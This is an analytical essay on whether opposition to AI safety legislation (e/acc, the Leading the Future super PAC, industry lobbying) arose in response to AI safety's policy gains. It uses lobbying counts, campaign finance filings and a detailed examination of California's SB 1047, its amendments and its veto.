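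Model Republic concluded that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to share mostly pro-industry articles, several of them attacks on "AI doomers". Only one post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, so the sponsors of the rest are uncertain. A common theme was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "woke". OpenAI's president would have had little reason to pay for that, which suggests several sponsors with different aims.

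These tests also raise doubts about AI safety groups. Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, has received $40 million from Anthropic. Transformer notes that Public First Action described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a company worth $380 billion. Yet AI safety had unpaid supporters and a shared culture before Anthropic existed, and a movement doesn't stop being one when a company starts paying for its advertisements. The same standard has to apply to e/acc. The important question is how closely e/acc is tied to Leading the Future. The clearest tie is Andreessen, who joined the e/acc founders in their 2023 conversation and later became one of the network's main donors.

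### Critics of AI safety who want regulation

Some of AI safety's harshest critics want stricter laws for AI companies. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on discriminatory systems, traces much of the movement's thinking to eugenics. She also called the people behind the accelerationist movement e/acc "absolutely bonkers" when it appeared in 2022, according to The New Atlantis.

Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, dismisses the claim that AGI is close as "typical Silicon Valley speculative hype". She objects that investors use this claim to justify building AI as fast as possible, whatever resources that takes, and that public debate treats enormous changes as something people can only adapt to. On this view, AI safety advocates and accelerationists make the same mistake of expecting machines far more capable than people, and disagree only about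 what to do.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that Black people already suffer. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers and overtook ethics research, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. They also note that most developers' safety policies set thresholds for weapons and loss of control but none for racial discrimination.

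The finding about race is partly a product of the method, which put each paper in a single category. Because the definition of ethics research included discrimination, a paper mainly about racial harm would normally have counted as ethics. The growth figures don't have this problem, but a growing share of papers doesn't by itself show that safety research displaced other research.

These critics disagree with AI safety advocates about which harms the law should address. They would join the opposition only if they campaigned against a safety bill, for example because it ignored discrimination. Some progressives are closer to being allies. Common Dreams reports that Demand Progress, an advocacy group, attacks Leading the Future over chatbots that allegedly flirt with children or help people plan shootings. The group can argue for safeguards without invoking the risk of extinction. Gage distinguishes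 AI safety groups from "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls the technology, and complains that a campaign finance tracker hides the difference by labeling both "pro-safety".

Conservatives who support Donald Trump but oppose preemption are also hard to classify. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Riccardi, in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*, names Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as the most notable Republican to distance himself from Trump's support for the industry. Someone who wants states to keep their powers helps AI safety advocates fight preemption, but might resist a strict federal safety law for the same reason.

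Hostility to "doomers" and hostility to regulation are different positions. Maréchal is hostile to doomers but not to regulation. By contrast, bayeslord valued alignment research while opposing AI safety's political program, and an executive can take extinction seriously but think a particular bill would do nothing to prevent it. Casado (2024), in *a16z partner Martin Casado*, comes closer to holding both positions. He asked for policy based on evidence and "not existential angst", and welcomed the veto of SB 1047, but he described those relieved by it as "advocates for common-sense AI regulation". There is a political reason to talk this way, since 58% of American adults in a Pew survey cited by the Los Angeles Times worried that government would not go far enough in regulating AI. A poll showing that people laugh at extinction scenarios would therefore be weak evidence of how many oppose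 safety laws.

### Lobby or countermovement

The evidence for ordinary lobbying is mostly about money and method. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes an "incredibly small group" of companies, executives and investors who are copying the cryptocurrency industry. It compares their approach to the heavy spending of oil and drug companies before them. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains the crypto model, in which a super PAC amasses a huge fund, punishes candidates who favor unwelcome rules and rewards friendly ones in both parties. The AI and crypto campaigns also share people. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for Leading the Future, also works for the crypto super PAC Fairshake, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz are among Fairshake's biggest donors.

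The advertisements also fit this account. Koltai found that Leading the Future funded one calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA". Neither mentioned AI. A movement usually wants to win people over to its cause, whereas a lobby can get by with the support of legislators it helped elect. But Public First's super PACs ran the same kind of advertisements, so leaving out AI doesn't show that a side has no movement behind it.

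Lobbying doesn't explain why e/acc appeared in 2022, before there was a bill to defeat, or why people with no AI investments joined it. It also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic, which Campaign Legal Center counts as part of the same industry influence operation, funds the side that supports AI safety laws. AI companies do have different commercial interests, but if those interests lead companies to fund both sides, they no longer explain why the opposition exists.

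The best case for calling the opposition a countermovement starts with e/acc. Its founders chose the name to mock effective altruism, and its main statement attacks that movement's "anti-AGI factions". It also offers reasons to care about AI that have nothing to do with compliance costs. It gave investors and technologists a common enemy, and Diani's definition allows companies to belong to a movement's network. The opposition also makes claims contrary to those of AI safety, which is all that Meyer and Staggenborg required of a countermovement.

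That account does not easily explain the purchased mailing list. If e/acc had many followers willing to work for the cause, Build American AI should not have needed to buy so many names. It also does little to explain the free-market institutes, which would have opposed these bills anyway, or the open-source developers, who often want other kinds of regulation.

The opposition to AI safety laws is better described as a coalition than as a movement or a lobby. It contains a small movement, but a few investors and executives supply most of its election money, and several of its members joined for reasons that predate the dispute over AI safety. Any claim about what caused the opposition therefore has to be tested on each part separately. The investors and developers who began spending heavily on AI politics in 2025 are the most likely to have been reacting to AI safety's gains, and the free-market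 institutes are the least likely.

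## Did AI safety's gains come first? The evidence of dates, lobbying reports and political spending

If AI safety's gains drove investors and developers into politics, the gains should have come first and the opposition's money soon after. Public events have clear dates, but lobbying reports give only the quarter, and election filings give the day a donation arrived, which may be months after the donor decided to give.

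### Gains and responses

No leading laboratory paused in response to the pause letter of March 22, 2023, but the letter brought the advocates' fears to newspapers and politicians. Vidomus lists such attention among the early signs of success. People who ran the leading laboratories then signed the extinction statement of May 30, and their signatures made the fears harder for officials to dismiss.

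President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, was the first gain with legal force. It required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the federal government. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, had a significant role in drafting the order's reporting and security requirements, according to a Politico story cited in OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*. Those requirements were the parts closest to what AI safety advocates wanted. The order was only partly theirs, since it also dealt with discrimination and the labeling of AI-generated material.

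Two days later the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Around the same time, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. The state bills came next. The table lists each gain with the next large public act by opponents.

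| AI safety gain | Opponents' next large public act | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 22, 2023 | Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, June 6, 2023 | 11 weeks |
| Extinction statement, May 30, 2023 | The same essay | 1 week |
| Biden's order, October 30, 2023, and the Bletchley summit, November 1–2 | Ben Horowitz announces that Andreessen Horowitz will fund candidates, December 14, 2023 | 6 weeks |
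| AI safety institutes, November 2023 | The Trump administration renames the American institute, June 2025 | 19 months |
| SB 1047 passes the California Senate, May 2024 | Investors and developers campaign against the bill, June to August 2024 | 1 to 3 months |
| The RAISE Act passes New York's legislature, June 12, 2025 | Leading the Future launches, August 25, 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Newsom signs SB 53, September 29, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, December 11, 2025 | 10 weeks |

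All but one of these lags are far shorter than a year, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because each lag runs to whichever act came next, and some act always follows. Applied in reverse, the same method would lead to the absurd conclusion that Andreessen's manifesto, published on October 16, 2023, provoked the order Biden signed two weeks later.

Luck could account for some of the short lags. Opponents took about eight steps of this size between June 2023 and December 2025, if we also count the manifesto and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025. The gaps between steps varied widely, and by a rough calculation the average wait from a random date in that period to the next step was a little over three months. Most of the lags in the table are shorter, but seven cases are too few to rule out luck.

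The opponents' targets are better evidence than their speed of whether they were reacting to AI safety's gains. Andreessen's June 2023 essay argued directly against people who predicted extinction and against the regulation they wanted. Horowitz's announcement that December concerned technology policy in general, including cryptocurrency, so Biden's order is a weaker explanation for it. Trump's order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but the only one it singled out was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which did not come from AI safety groups. The order's arrival ten weeks after SB 53 may therefore be a coincidence.

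The safety institutes provoked very little opposition at first. They could test only the models that developers chose to submit and could not stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the organizations that asked Congress in October 2024 to make the American institute permanent. This supports Meyer and Staggenborg's view that a movement's success produces a countermovement only when it threatens somebody. Companies tolerated official recognition of AI risk and fought hardest over bills that would bind them.

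### What lobbying reports can date

Hundreds of organizations that never published a manifesto have lobbied the federal government on AI, and their quarterly reports allow a wider test. The reports don't divide their totals by issue, so nobody knows how much of the money went to AI, as Henshall (2024) points out in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*. ProPublica, whose database collects the reports, also notes that lobbyists round their income to the nearest $10,000 and that some organizations include costs that don't belong, such as lobbying of state governments.

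Analysts therefore tend to count filers instead of dollars. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, searches the forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" (*AI Lobby Expands*). Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter AI laws, also searches for related subjects such as autonomous vehicles and data centers. The counts of organizations below come from OpenSecrets data, and the counts of individual lobbyists come from *Generative Influence*, a Public Citizen study (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026).

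| Year | Organizations that reported lobbying on AI | Change | Individual lobbyists on AI issues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | | 1,332 | |
| 2023 | 451 | +185% | 2,210 | +66% |
| 2024 | 648 | +44% | 3,101 | +40% |
| 2025 | 774 | +19% | 3,570 | +15% |

The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Henshall, the 2024 figure from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and the 2025 figure from Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major*, a reprint of an OpenSecrets analysis. Counts for part of a year can mislead. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* gave 462 organizations for part of 2024, barely more than in 2023, which would suggest that the surge had ended, but the full year's count was 40% higher.

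Both series grew fastest in 2023, before any AI safety bill had passed a state legislature, and slowed in 2025, when New York and California passed such bills. If those bills had driven federal lobbying as a whole, one would expect the opposite. Part of the slowdown may be saturation, because by 2025 about a quarter of federal lobbyists already worked on AI issues.

OpenSecrets counted 129 groups lobbying on AI in the first quarter of 2023, 235 in the second and 323 in the third. The largest percentage jump came right after the pause letter, which seems to favor the causal premise, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14, eight days before the letter, and quarterly reports can't separate the effects of two events that close together. The third quarter ended a month before Biden signed his order, so the order can't have started the increase, although lobbyists may have known it was coming.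 On October 26, Axios (2023) was already reporting that groups from performing artists to food distributors had hired firms to work on AI.

Biden's order may still have changed where lobbyists went. In *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, an earlier Public Citizen study, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) found that 323 lobbyists lobbied the White House on AI issues in the first quarter of 2023 and 931 did in the fourth. They attribute the growth to both the order and the rapid development of AI. The order came a month into the fourth quarter, so the total for that quarter doesn't separate lobbyists who were trying to shape the order from those who were reacting to it.

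Andreessen Horowitz appears to have started lobbying on AI early. Izaguirre (2023), in *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, found that more than 30 groups had mentioned AI in their lobbying reports for the first time in the last quarter of 2022 or the first quarter of 2023. These appear to include Andreessen Horowitz, which spent $330,000 on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2023, and the National Venture Capital Association, which spent $489,000. Those sums cover every issue they lobbied on. The first quarter ended nine days after the pause letter, so the letter probably didn't prompt them to start lobbying on AI.

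The developers were slower to start lobbying. OpenSecrets found that Anthropic began in 2023 and spent $210,000 in the first nine months of that year, lobbying for more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology and on a bill to create public computing resources for research. OpenAI reported no lobbying in those months and registered toward the end of the year. In 2025 Anthropic spent $3.1 million and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*.

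Professional lobbying on catastrophic risk seems to be just as recent. ProPublica's database includes an engagement, registered in 2023, on "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". One registration is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that an established safety lobby was already working in Washington when the investors arrived. If AI safety's early success alarmed the investors, that success was with the press and officials.

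Most of the organizations in these counts are not part of the opposition. Some want more regulation. In the first nine months of 2023, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union lobbied on six bills that would regulate AI. Others have unrelated interests. The Association of American Publishers and Spotify are among the newcomers in Izaguirre's chart, and they were probably more concerned about copyright than about extinction. Truthout describes a filing in which Lockheed Martin listed artificial intelligence alongside hypersonic missiles and the F-35. Some of the growth also comes from a change in vocabulary. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that people who had lobbied on technology before had probably "rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists.

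The subjects of lobbying in 2025 fit the causal premise better than the number of lobbyists does. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) reports that federal preemption of state AI rules was a dominant subject that year, and that AI lobbying income reached a record in the last quarter. Companies have little reason to seek preemption until states begin to pass laws. But only a small part of state AI legislation concerns catastrophic risk, so the lobbying is stronger evidence that the states provoked the industry than that AI safety did.

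Federal lobbying reports also don't cover state legislatures, where AI safety bills advanced. A company that sent ten lobbyists to Sacramento to fight SB 1047, for example, did not have to list them in its federal reports. Testing the prediction that opposition would concentrate on the legislatures considering safety bills therefore requires state records.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a clearer test because its founders created it solely for AI policy. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) reported the launch on August 25, 2025. In its press release, the network promised to fight what it considered unnecessary regulation and to support "policies that unlock the transformative and economic benefits of AI". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*, described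 the network the next day as a campaign against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them.

The launch came 11 weeks after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, and eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The timing fits Zald's analysis of risk and reward, in which organizing is most worthwhile when a group is losing but can still change the result. In August 2025 New York's governor had not yet signed the RAISE Act, and California's legislature was still considering SB 53.

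The network's choice of targets is stronger evidence than its timing. NOTUS (2026), a news site that covers Washington, reports that the network wanted to help candidates of either party who supported a "national regulatory framework for AI", a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for blocking state laws. By the end of January 2026 the network had entered only two congressional races, one of them to oppose Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Donors who cared mainly about taxes or electricity for data centers would have had little reason to start with him.

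It is less clear when the donors decided to act. In Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August 15 to December 31, 2025, the first large donation is $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on August 22, with half credited to each of its founders. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on September 12, eighteen days after news reports had named them as backers, so they had clearly decided before they paid.

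The same is probably true of Andreessen Horowitz, since few donors commit $25 million within a week. Some of the planning may have come before the Senate vote on July 1 or even the vote in New York. If it did, something else gave the donors the idea, perhaps earlier state bills such as SB 1047, though the votes may have made them more determined. The filing, which the committee submitted on January 30, 2026, more than five months after the first donation, doesn't show whether it did.

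That same day the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. The committees' reports show that Leading the Future took in $50.3 million, including about $211,000 in bank interest. NOTUS also reports that the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to an affiliate called Think Big, and that Joe Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to another called American Mission. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives totals for the whole group of committees of $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in hand. About $74 million of the announced $125 million does not appear in the reports for 2025.

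Some of the $74 million could have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which reports its total income only once a year, to the tax authorities. (NOTUS says that Leading the Future gave this group $5 million, but the committee's own report lists $500,000.) The network's figures make it unlikely that the nonprofit received all of it. If the network had raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it had already spent $55 million. The committees had spent less than $2 million outside the network, so the nonprofit would have had to spend more than $50 million in about four months.

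A simpler explanation is that the $125 million included money promised but not yet given. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $25 million by the end of March 2026, twice what each had given by December. That brought the committee's total to $75.5 million. The network may also have counted a second $25 million that Brockman later decided not to give. Scripps News still described the group as "funded by $125 million" after Bores lost his primary in June 2026.

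The opposition therefore had less money in 2025 than it advertised. Comparing the announced total with that year's state bills would exaggerate how strong the response was and how quickly it came. The announcement was still a political act, because money that donors have only promised may deter a legislator.

Election filings also leave gaps in the record of political spending. Transformer lists an affiliate, Building the Future, that had spent $2.51 million on a single candidate by December 1, 2026, but had reported no income in its latest accounts, which ran to September 30. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis that found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The safety side's filings have a similar gap. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC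 keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC that backs pro-regulation Democrats, received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026. The filing need not name the nonprofit's own donors.

### Other explanations of the timing

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is older than any of the gains in the table, so its founders can't have been reacting to AI safety's laws. If bayeslord's memories are right, the founders may have been reacting to AI safety's money and prestige. The timing counts against the success premise for e/acc. E/acc's ideas do little to explain Leading the Future, because they had been available since 2022 and donors didn't create the super PAC until 2025.

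The AI boom is the explanation that best fits the lobbying figures. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 through 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The growth spread across nearly every industry, as one would expect if companies were responding to the technology itself. In 2023, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic and Google $2 billion. The number of lobbyists who named data centers in their reports rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. Very few of them can have been responding to AI safety advocates, who mostly campaign on other issues.

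The boom may also explain some of the election spending. Scripps News found that races receiving money linked to Leading the Future clustered in Georgia, New York and Texas, where data center development is concentrated. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps that the spending depended mainly on whether a candidate would build data centers or deregulate AI. New York fits either explanation, since it also passed the RAISE Act. The boom doesn't explain why the network opposed Bores so early.

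Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that the AI donors were drawing on the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC success in the 2024 election. *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, also describes Leading the Future as modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The center is a party to the conflict, but the two groups' overlap in donors and staff supports the comparison.

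This explanation accounts for timing that AI safety's gains don't explain. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and if a threatening bill were enough, investors could have launched an AI super PAC that autumn. But the crypto campaign did not face its main test until November, and Newsom's veto had removed the immediate threat. Groups that want to influence a midterm also usually start raising money the year before. With the crypto campaign as a model and a midterm due in 2026, 2025 was a likely year for an AI super PAC. Donors could learn from the crypto campaign how to spend their money, but they still needed a reason to spend it on AI.

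The 2024 election brought the opposition new allies. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, and the House passed the moratorium four months later. The change of government explains the moratorium attempt well, since a bill to block state laws would have had poor prospects under Biden. It explains Leading the Future less directly, because donors who trusted the White House to protect them would have had less need for a super PAC. But after the Senate's lopsided vote against the moratorium, they could see that a friendly president was not enough, and a super PAC can pressure Congress.

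State laws on other subjects may be the most serious rival explanation. Legislatures have passed rules on deepfakes, hiring and discrimination, most of which owe little to AI safety groups. A company facing dozens of such laws would want federal preemption even if nobody had warned about extinction. Trump's attention to Colorado's discrimination law and the emphasis on preemption in 2025 lobbying both fit this account. The early attack on Bores fits it less well, because many state legislators had sponsored other kinds of AI bills.

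The success premise holds for the super PAC Leading the Future, which appeared 29 months after the pause letter and after two state legislatures had passed major safety bills. It fails for e/acc and probably for Andreessen Horowitz's first lobbying on AI. The causal premise is plausible for Leading the Future but fails for the growth of AI lobbying in general. The AI boom and the crypto example might still have produced a fund without the safety bills, but it would probably have been smaller or had different targets. Letters or planning papers from the first half of 2025 would be better evidence than the public filings, because they could show which laws the donors were discussing when they decided to give.

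## Whose interests were threatened: the fight over California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill is the clearest test of Meyer and Staggenborg's second condition, that a movement's goals threaten somebody's interests. The drafts and many of the opponents' letters are public, so we can compare what the bill would have cost with what opponents claimed.

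The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill together with two other advocacy groups, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists nine opponents, all trade associations, and about 40 supporters. The supporters included AI safety groups and roughly as many companies and investors, among them the AI startups Imbue and Elicit.

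### What the bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". If $N$ is the number of calculations used to train a model and $p$ is the market price of one calculation, the model was covered only if

$$N > 10^{26} \quad \text{and} \quad pN > \$100\ \text{million}$$

A company that fine-tuned (trained further on new data) someone else's covered model took on the same duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could change the calculation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

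Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with trade secrets removed. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious misconduct by a largely unsupervised AI; or harms of similar gravity. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, and protected whistleblowers.

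If a violation hurt people or property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

Very few companies would have paid these costs, and none immediately. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing needed to reach the threshold. But according to a figure that opponents cited, the computing used for leading models was multiplying by about 4.1 each year. At that rate a tenfold gap would close in around 20 months, so the largest developers could expect their next models to be covered.

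### How the amendments changed it

The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 in May. Legislators then amended it five times between June 5 and August 22, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

| | April 2024 | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations, or similar performance on common benchmarks | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million, or fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |
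| Safety standard | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, no perjury clause |
| Shutdown | Models the developer could not certify as safe | Covered models, and copies the developer controls | Only models and copies the developer controls |
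| Outside audits | As appropriate | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |

Anthropic had recommended many of the August changes, according to Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group. The company then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it found some parts "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024)). Most of the changes made the bill easier to comply with, but the earlier date for audits made it stricter.

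### Startups

The claim that SB 1047 threatened startups was more plausible in April than in August. The April version covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ calculations, however little it cost. Training gets cheaper over time, so a small company might eventually have built such a model. By August, the bill had a $100 million floor on training costs, which removed that problem, but opponents kept making the claim.

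Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended it in a letter to Wiener dated August 2, arguing that even young AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. The firm cited several companies in its own portfolio that had raised more than that. Raising $100 million is different from spending it on computing for one model, but some of these companies might still have crossed the threshold. The firm had a direct interest in them, and told Wiener that it managed investments in nearly 100 AI developers.

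The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and predicted that the number would soon triple. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models had been trained from scratch, and the threshold for that was 10²⁶. The firm's warning that fixed thresholds become outdated was a better argument. American export rules of the 1990s restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The bill's $100 million minimum largely addressed this problem, because if the price of computing halves, a developer has to use twice as much to reach it.

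The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. But the bill defined developers as only those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The firm was right that the bill set no minimum dollar cost for fine-tuning, and the August amendments added one. Wiener replied that the "vast majority" of AI startups would have no new duties, which was clearly true of the final version.

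Startups could still have suffered indirectly. Many build products on a large developer's model and would have lost access if a court had ordered that model shut down. Andreessen Horowitz gave this risk only one sentence, but it describes most startups' position better than the claim that the law would bind them.

The firm's broader "Little Tech" argument, that small companies can't afford the lawyers regulation requires, is often right when a law applies to big and small companies alike. But SB 1047 would have applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on computing for a single model. For a company at that threshold, a hypothetical $3 million compliance cost would have added 3% to its computing bill.

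Democrats on the House Science Committee made a different argument in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly. They worried that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could influence the regulator to protect their power. The Democrats wanted small firms to have ways to comply with the same requirements, which is nearly the opposite of exempting them.

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, made its own argument about small companies, pointing out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to much of the computing and many of the large models that startups need. Early versions of the bill therefore required cloud companies and developers of covered models to publish their prices and not discriminate between customers. This was the clause most directly useful to startups, but Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter on their behalf did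 not mention it. The final text of the bill omits it.

### Open-weight models

A duty to shut down every copy of a model would have effectively banned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, also objected in April that developers would have to monitor every later use of their models to report safety incidents.

The June amendments excluded copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement, and the Assembly committee assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would contain no kill switch. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the new definition still said "a covered model" without specifying that the developer had to control it. The final text added that condition, and it required incident reports on modified copies only if the developer controlled them.

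A more serious difficulty was that the developer had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, including copies others had fine-tuned below the threshold. The committee doubted whether a developer could guarantee this. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-4's training, and guidance from OpenAI that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000. That is one 65-millionth of the training data, but the bill made the original developer answerable for fine-tuning that used up to almost a third as much computing as the original training. "Reasonable care" is a weaker duty than a guarantee, but nobody could say beforehand how much care a court would require from a company that releases a model it knows strangers can alter cheaply.

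Of the three claims, this one has the most support in the text. The bill was also a material threat to Meta, which published its Llama models openly. Meta's state policy manager told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation. Startups that relied on Meta's free models had reason to worry too, even though the law would never have applied to them.

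### Criminal liability

Andreessen Horowitz had said publicly that the bill could expose founders to criminal liability, which Wiener called misleading. The claim was based on a provision, in the bill until August, that required a senior officer of each covered developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harm its model might cause and how far its safety plan might fail to prevent it.

The firm conceded that perjury requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been a crime. It objected that officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain dangers, and would protect themselves by listing every conceivable risk. That is a reasonable objection to a badly designed form, but it is much narrower than the claim that the bill threatened to imprison startup founders, few of whom would have had to sign anything. The August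 amendments removed the perjury clause, and the penalties in the final chapter on developers were civil.

The firm was right that those civil penalties were new. Companies already had a general duty of ordinary care under California law, but software contracts often limit what customers can recover, and the bill let the state sue.

### The precedent

Some opponents were at least as worried about the laws that might follow SB 1047 as about the bill itself. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz predicted that it would "set a precedent for other states", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Brice (2024) likewise reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that it would have set a de facto national standard because there was no federal law.

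The firm's letter also identified a principle that SB 1047 would set as a precedent. American technology law usually applies once a company sells something to the public, but the bill imposed duties before training started. If a legislature can do that to a $100 million model, it can later do it to a $10 million one.

No amendment can resolve this kind of objection, because even a higher threshold reduces the bill's cost but leaves the precedent in place. This may explain why opposition continued after legislators had resolved many of the complaints in the August letter, including those about the perjury clause, the fine-tuning floor, the shutdown definition and the lack of protection for confidential reports. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, still welcomed the veto.

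### Innovation, China and the larger values

In April a coalition of trade associations objected mainly that SB 1047 might conflict with federal guidance and add to a patchwork of state rules. By June startup founders were campaigning against the bill as a threat to innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). In an August letter, Andreessen Horowitz added that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up and that developers would leave California. CalChamber had already raised concerns about open source and criminal penalties in April, but now people who would never file a safety plan were repeating them.

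The arguments about California and China don't fit together well. The firm thought courts would confine the law to California, so developers could escape it by moving. If so, the state might lose jobs, but a laboratory that moved to Texas would still be American and China would gain little. If developers could not escape the law by moving, the argument about China is stronger, but fewer would have a reason to leave California.

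Supporters also appealed to larger values. The Assembly committee's analysis opens by quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies mention possible human extinction. Debating the fine-tuning threshold was unlikely to settle much when supporters were appealing to survival and opponents to prosperity and national strength.

The fight over SB 1047 partly supports Meyer and Staggenborg's view that such values help opposition last. Appeals to innovation and open source brought in founders and programmers who would not have joined over a complaint about paperwork. But because the trade associations have permanent staff and paying members, they also kept fighting AI laws for years, often with the same narrow argument about inconsistent rules. Larger values seem to have mattered more for recruiting volunteers than for keeping professional lobbyists at work.

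The bill's opponents did not win over the legislature. The Assembly passed the final bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Senate votes against the bill had risen from one to nine, while the bill had mostly become easier to comply with.

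### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings and could give the public a false sense of security.

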